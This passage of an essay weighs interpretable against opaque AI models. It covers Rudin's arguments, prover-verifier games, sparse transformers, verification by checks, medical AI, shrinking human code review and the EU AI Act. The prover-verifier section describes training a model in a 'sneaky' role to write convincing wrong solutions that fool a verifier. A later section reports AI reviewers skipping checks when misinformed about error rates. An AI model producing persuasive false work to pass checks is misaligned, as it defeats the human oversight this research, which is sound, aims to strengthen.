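Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues against Breiman using his own observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. When many models fit, at least one is more likely to be simple, and modern computers can search for it. This is consistent with the earlier proof from bounded optimality, which allows the best comprehensible program to equal the best program overall.

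The argument is persuasive for tables with meaningful columns, where people have already solved much of the problem by choosing what to record. It is less persuasive for images and text. Rudin accepted that deep learning had brought major gains in computer vision, but she thought designers could still make vision models somewhat interpretable without losing accuracy. Nobody has found a short list of rules that does what a large language model does.

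If a readable model is as accurate as an opaque one, there is little reason to build the opaque one and explain it afterwards. Rudin pointed out that a separate explanation cannot match the original model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user can't tell which cases those are. Even an explanation that always predicts the model's answer may rely on different factors. ProPublica journalists approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin replied that it might instead be using age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

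### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, measured how much performance language models lose when they have to write comprehensible solutions to school arithmetic problems. They first trained a model only to give correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answers were right.

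In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each of a model's solutions was correct. They made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model often got wrong, where a supervisor most needs to notice mistakes.

The team's remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In the main experiments the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's initial training computation. Each round works as follows:

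1. The prover writes many solutions to problems with known answers, some right and some wrong.
2. The verifier learns to give the right ones higher scores.
3. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for convincing wrong ones.
4. The new solutions go into the verifier's training material for the next round.

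Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution, minus its average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. Let c be 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if not, and let h be 1 in the helpful role and 0 in the sneaky one. The prover's reward is

(2c − 1)(2h − 1)V′ if V′ > 0, and −1 otherwise.

A convincing wrong solution therefore earns V′ in the sneaky role and loses V′ in the helpful one. The sneaky role exposes the verifier to tricks that would otherwise fool it.

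Over several rounds the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, and by the end they judged them as well as they had judged the original model's. So the small verifier was a reasonable substitute for a human reader. But training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller, and with one as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The team had not tuned every setting, so other sizes might work under other conditions.

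The prover gained only about half as much accuracy as the model trained for correct answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final scores at 60 per cent for the prover and 80 per cent for the other model. That is a large loss of accuracy for the sake of comprehensibility, but it comes from a single set of easy problems. Kirchner and colleagues also suspected that the loss was larger than necessary because they required the same text to serve as both the model's working and its explanation to the reader.

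Kim and Lee trained one model, the solver, only to get answers right, and a second, the translator, to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier could check. The solver answered 57.0 per cent of the test problems correctly, and the translated solutions were correct for 56.9 per cent. A single model trained for both jobs answered 22.3 per cent correctly. However, that model could not reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of the gap. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

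If the result holds up, designers could use extra computing to run a second model and get checkable answers with almost no loss of accuracy. Michie and Johnston hoped cheaper machines would make this kind of trade possible. But the translator is also the kind of explanatory front end they rejected. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it reaches the solver's answer, even if its reasoning is completely different. Such a translation is enough for confirming an answer, but not for learning how the solver works or when it will fail.

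Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Roytburg and colleagues note that some studies define legibility by how well a weak checker can catch bad answers, while others define it by whether a person can follow the text. The trade-offs reported in different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

### Making the network itself readable

Making the network's own method readable takes far more resources. Each neuron in an ordinary transformer has many connections, so training can spread one concept over many neurons and use one neuron for several concepts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, prevented much of this by forcing most of the connection weights to zero, because a neuron with few connections cannot easily share a concept with many others. After each training step they kept only the largest weights, and they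 gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in a thousand remained.

The team trained these networks on Python programs and tested them on twenty simple tasks. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average value. The circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

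One task was to close quoted text with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has only nine connections. One neuron responds to an opening mark of either type, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the network uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

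Another circuit determines whether a list in a program sits inside a second list and so needs two closing brackets. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the network leave out a bracket, and it did. Very long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary networks of similar ability. The researchers had predicted the mistake from the steps of the method, which they could never have done with Thompson's table.

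Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary networks of comparable ability, both to train and to run. If the price of computing halved every two years, it would take 13 to 20 years to offset that difference, and ordinary networks would benefit from the same fall in prices. Gao and colleagues think some of the waste is avoidable, but they do not expect sparse networks ever to match the most capable models. Interpreting each circuit also took about one researcher-day, which the computing figures do not include.

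*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights and found that a substantial fraction of those remaining in sparse networks could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary networks. This gives a designer more for the extra computing but does not reduce the amount needed.

An option that may take less computing power is to study an ordinary model through a sparse one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse network alongside an existing ordinary network, with translations between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back, the ordinary network became much more likely to write the other mark. They suggested using this method on a few important behaviours, such as deception, instead of explaining a whole model. The results are preliminary,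 and the researchers acknowledged that advanced models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

### Checking the answer and ignoring the method

Given these drawbacks, a good alternative is to let the machine use any method and check the result. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when this is safe for a person with limited time. The person puts a series of small checks to a language model, accepts its claim once enough have passed, and rejects it as soon as one fails. If each check has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, the person can keep the risk of accepting one below any chosen level, however the model responds.

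How much work sampling saves depends on how errors are distributed. Suppose a conference schedule must meet 100 requirements and violates exactly one. Checking one requirement at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding the violation. To have a 95 per cent chance, the organiser has to check 95 of the 100, so sampling saves almost no work.

Checking works much better for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Computing the product of two 100 × 100 matrices A and B in the standard way takes a million multiplications. To check a claimed answer C without knowing how the machine found it, one can choose a random column r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the two differ at least half the time. Each comparison takes at most 30,000 multiplications, and five comparisons leave at most a 1 in 32 chance of missing an error.

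Reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewer gets each check right 98 per cent of the time, and the model always answers adequately, a true claim has about a 90 per cent chance of passing five checks but only a 67 per cent chance of passing twenty. Adding checks makes false claims less likely to pass, but it also makes the reviewer more likely to reject true ones.

A computer can do almost all of the checking of mathematical proofs. Lean is a programming language in which people or machines can write proofs so exactly that a small program can confirm every step. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, as TNW reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that those without them could contain errors. Somebody still has to follow the arguments in those manuscripts,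 so their legibility matters as much as before.

Even with a formal proof, someone has to check the theorem's statement and definitions, although these are usually much shorter than the proof. Zhang and colleagues note that the formal theorem may differ from the claim its author had in mind. In Lean's standard library, for instance, dividing a number by zero gives zero, so a familiar formula may not mean quite what a reader expects.

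A verified proof that nobody can read establishes that a theorem is true, and mathematicians can build on it, but it may not help them understand why the theorem is true or what to try next. For example, a computer can prove that every even number from 4 to 1,000 is the sum of two primes by listing a pair for each of the 499 numbers. The list is easy to check, but it gives no reason to expect that 1,002 is also the sum of two primes.

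Thompson's table had the same limitation. Michie and Johnston demanded that people be able to refute a machine's decision, and they also demanded concepts that people and machines can share. Checking, where a good check exists, meets only the first demand. A proof at least consists of reasons, so mathematicians may eventually find a usable idea in one that was unreadable at first.

### Medicine and other cases without a proof

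Nobody can prove a diagnosis like a theorem, but hospitals can count how often a program's diagnoses turn out to be correct. The philosopher Alex John London defended opaque programs on this basis in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still do not fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. Many other treatments did not work, even though the theories behind them were plausible. London concluded that careful testing protects patients better than a convincing explanation does, and that insisting on explanations could harm patients if it makes programs less accurate.

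His argument is strong where the test closely matches the use. A well-known case shows what can go wrong otherwise. A program that learned from hospital records found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the records because hospitals had sent the asthma patients straight to intensive care. More records of the same kind would have confirmed the prediction, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. Doctors could see the problem because the program had written what it learned as a readable rule.

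London's defenders could reply that hospitals should test what happens when doctors act on a program's advice, as they would test a drug. Such a trial would probably reveal the mistake, but some patients might be harmed first. Reading the rule was quicker and safer. So even someone who cares only about accuracy has a reason to want a readable method, because it can reveal faults that the available tests would miss.

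Testing also takes many cases. If a system's true error rate is q, the chance that n audits in a row find no error is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to about 5 per cent when n is 3/q. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) recommends roughly this number of clean audits before anyone skips review. That means 300 audits for an error rate of 1 per cent and 30,000 for a rate of 1 in 10,000. The audits are evidence only about the kind of task they covered, so a hospital that changes its scanners or begins to see different patients may have to start again.

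A wrong estimate of reliability can be worse than none. In an experiment for *Counting the Bandages*, reviewers, apparently language models, checked drafts with an error rate of 30 per cent. When told the true rate, they looked something up in every review, and no wrong figure reached the client. When told the rate was 3 per cent, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 per cent of cases. They could recognise the errors, since they corrected the wrong figure whenever they looked up a line that exposed it. Human reviewers may behave differently, but the operators at the steel mill had also stopped intervening when intervention was needed.

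For some decisions, even this kind of counting is impossible. Michie and Johnston's air-defence officer has no record of thousands of real missile attacks to check the computer against, and he must act before he can see whether the missiles arrive. A judge who keeps someone in jail never learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. In such cases people have to examine the grounds for a decision before acting on it.

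People don't always need to understand the whole method, but a judge who uses COMPAS needs to know at least what it leaves out. Rudin reports that it does not include the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to consider separately, and she suspects that many of them do not realise this. With a transparent model, judges could see the omission for themselves.

### Who has time to read?

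Michie and Johnston thought people could afford comprehensible programs because machines get cheaper and human labour does not. But reading a machine's work is also human labour. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows what happened when one software company's machines began producing far more for people to read.

In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. Output per active developer roughly doubled by April 2026, when AI wrote or helped to write about 90 per cent of the changes. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

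| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The reviewers had not become lazier. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so even with the fall from 39 to 21 per cent, about 1.7 times as many reviews had comments. That is slightly more per reviewer than before, and He and colleagues likewise found that the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, and most of the extra work reviewers took on was approving changes without comment.

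The engineer could point out that the share of changes developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and that AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. If automated review works this well, slowing production so that people can read everything would waste the machines' main advantage.

He and colleagues are more cautious, because their measures show only that quality did not drop suddenly. The measures miss faults that nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to change in a few years. The company was also unusually well suited to AI tools, and the study covers less than a year after the order. AI-written changes that people did review took about 20 per cent longer than comparable changes to get from first review to acceptance, so a lack of human attention was already slowing the work down.

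The shortage of attention also supports Michie and Johnston's argument. If a reviewer's time costs a dollar a minute, and a clearer version of a change would save ten minutes, the company should be willing to spend up to ten dollars on computing to produce it. As computing gets cheaper, more such improvements become worthwhile. Kim and Lee's translator, for example, uses extra computing to make a solution easier to check.

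But the clearer version saves time only if somebody reads it. It is worth an average of $8.90 per change if people review 89 per cent of changes, and $6.80 if they review 68 per cent. Once a company stops reading a category of output, it loses both the saving and the commercial reason to keep that output readable. The 1984 premise therefore supports comprehensible methods only where people have already decided that somebody must look. It gives them no reason to decide this, and the growing volume of machine output puts pressure on them to stop looking. Spending on machines doesn't necessarily fall either. At this company, the monthly bill for its main AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

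### What European law requires

Governments can require someone to inspect AI systems whether or not inspection saves money. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has a similar purpose to the certificates that Michie and Johnston proposed. Its main duties apply to high-risk systems, including AI used in recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices.

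Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough that the organisations using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. Developers must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks, and, where applicable, information that helps to explain its output. The duty concerns outputs more than methods, so a developer could probably comply with a network whose workings nobody can follow, as long as users knew what its results meant and when not to rely on them.

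Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be aware of the temptation to trust it too much. They may use separate explanation tools to interpret the output, so the Act allows the kind of front end that Michie and Johnston rejected and Rudin distrusts. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This rule requires them to check the result, however the system found the match.

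Article 86 gives anyone who suffers a significant harmful decision based on certain high-risk systems the right to demand a "clear and meaningful" explanation from the organisation that made the decision. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank that refuses a loan might have to disclose that an AI system produced the credit score and that missed payments were the main reason for the refusal, but it would probably not have to describe how the network calculated the score. The right does not cover systems that manage critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply, although Articles 13 and 14 do.

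Developers originally had to meet the high-risk duties from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amending law has postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).
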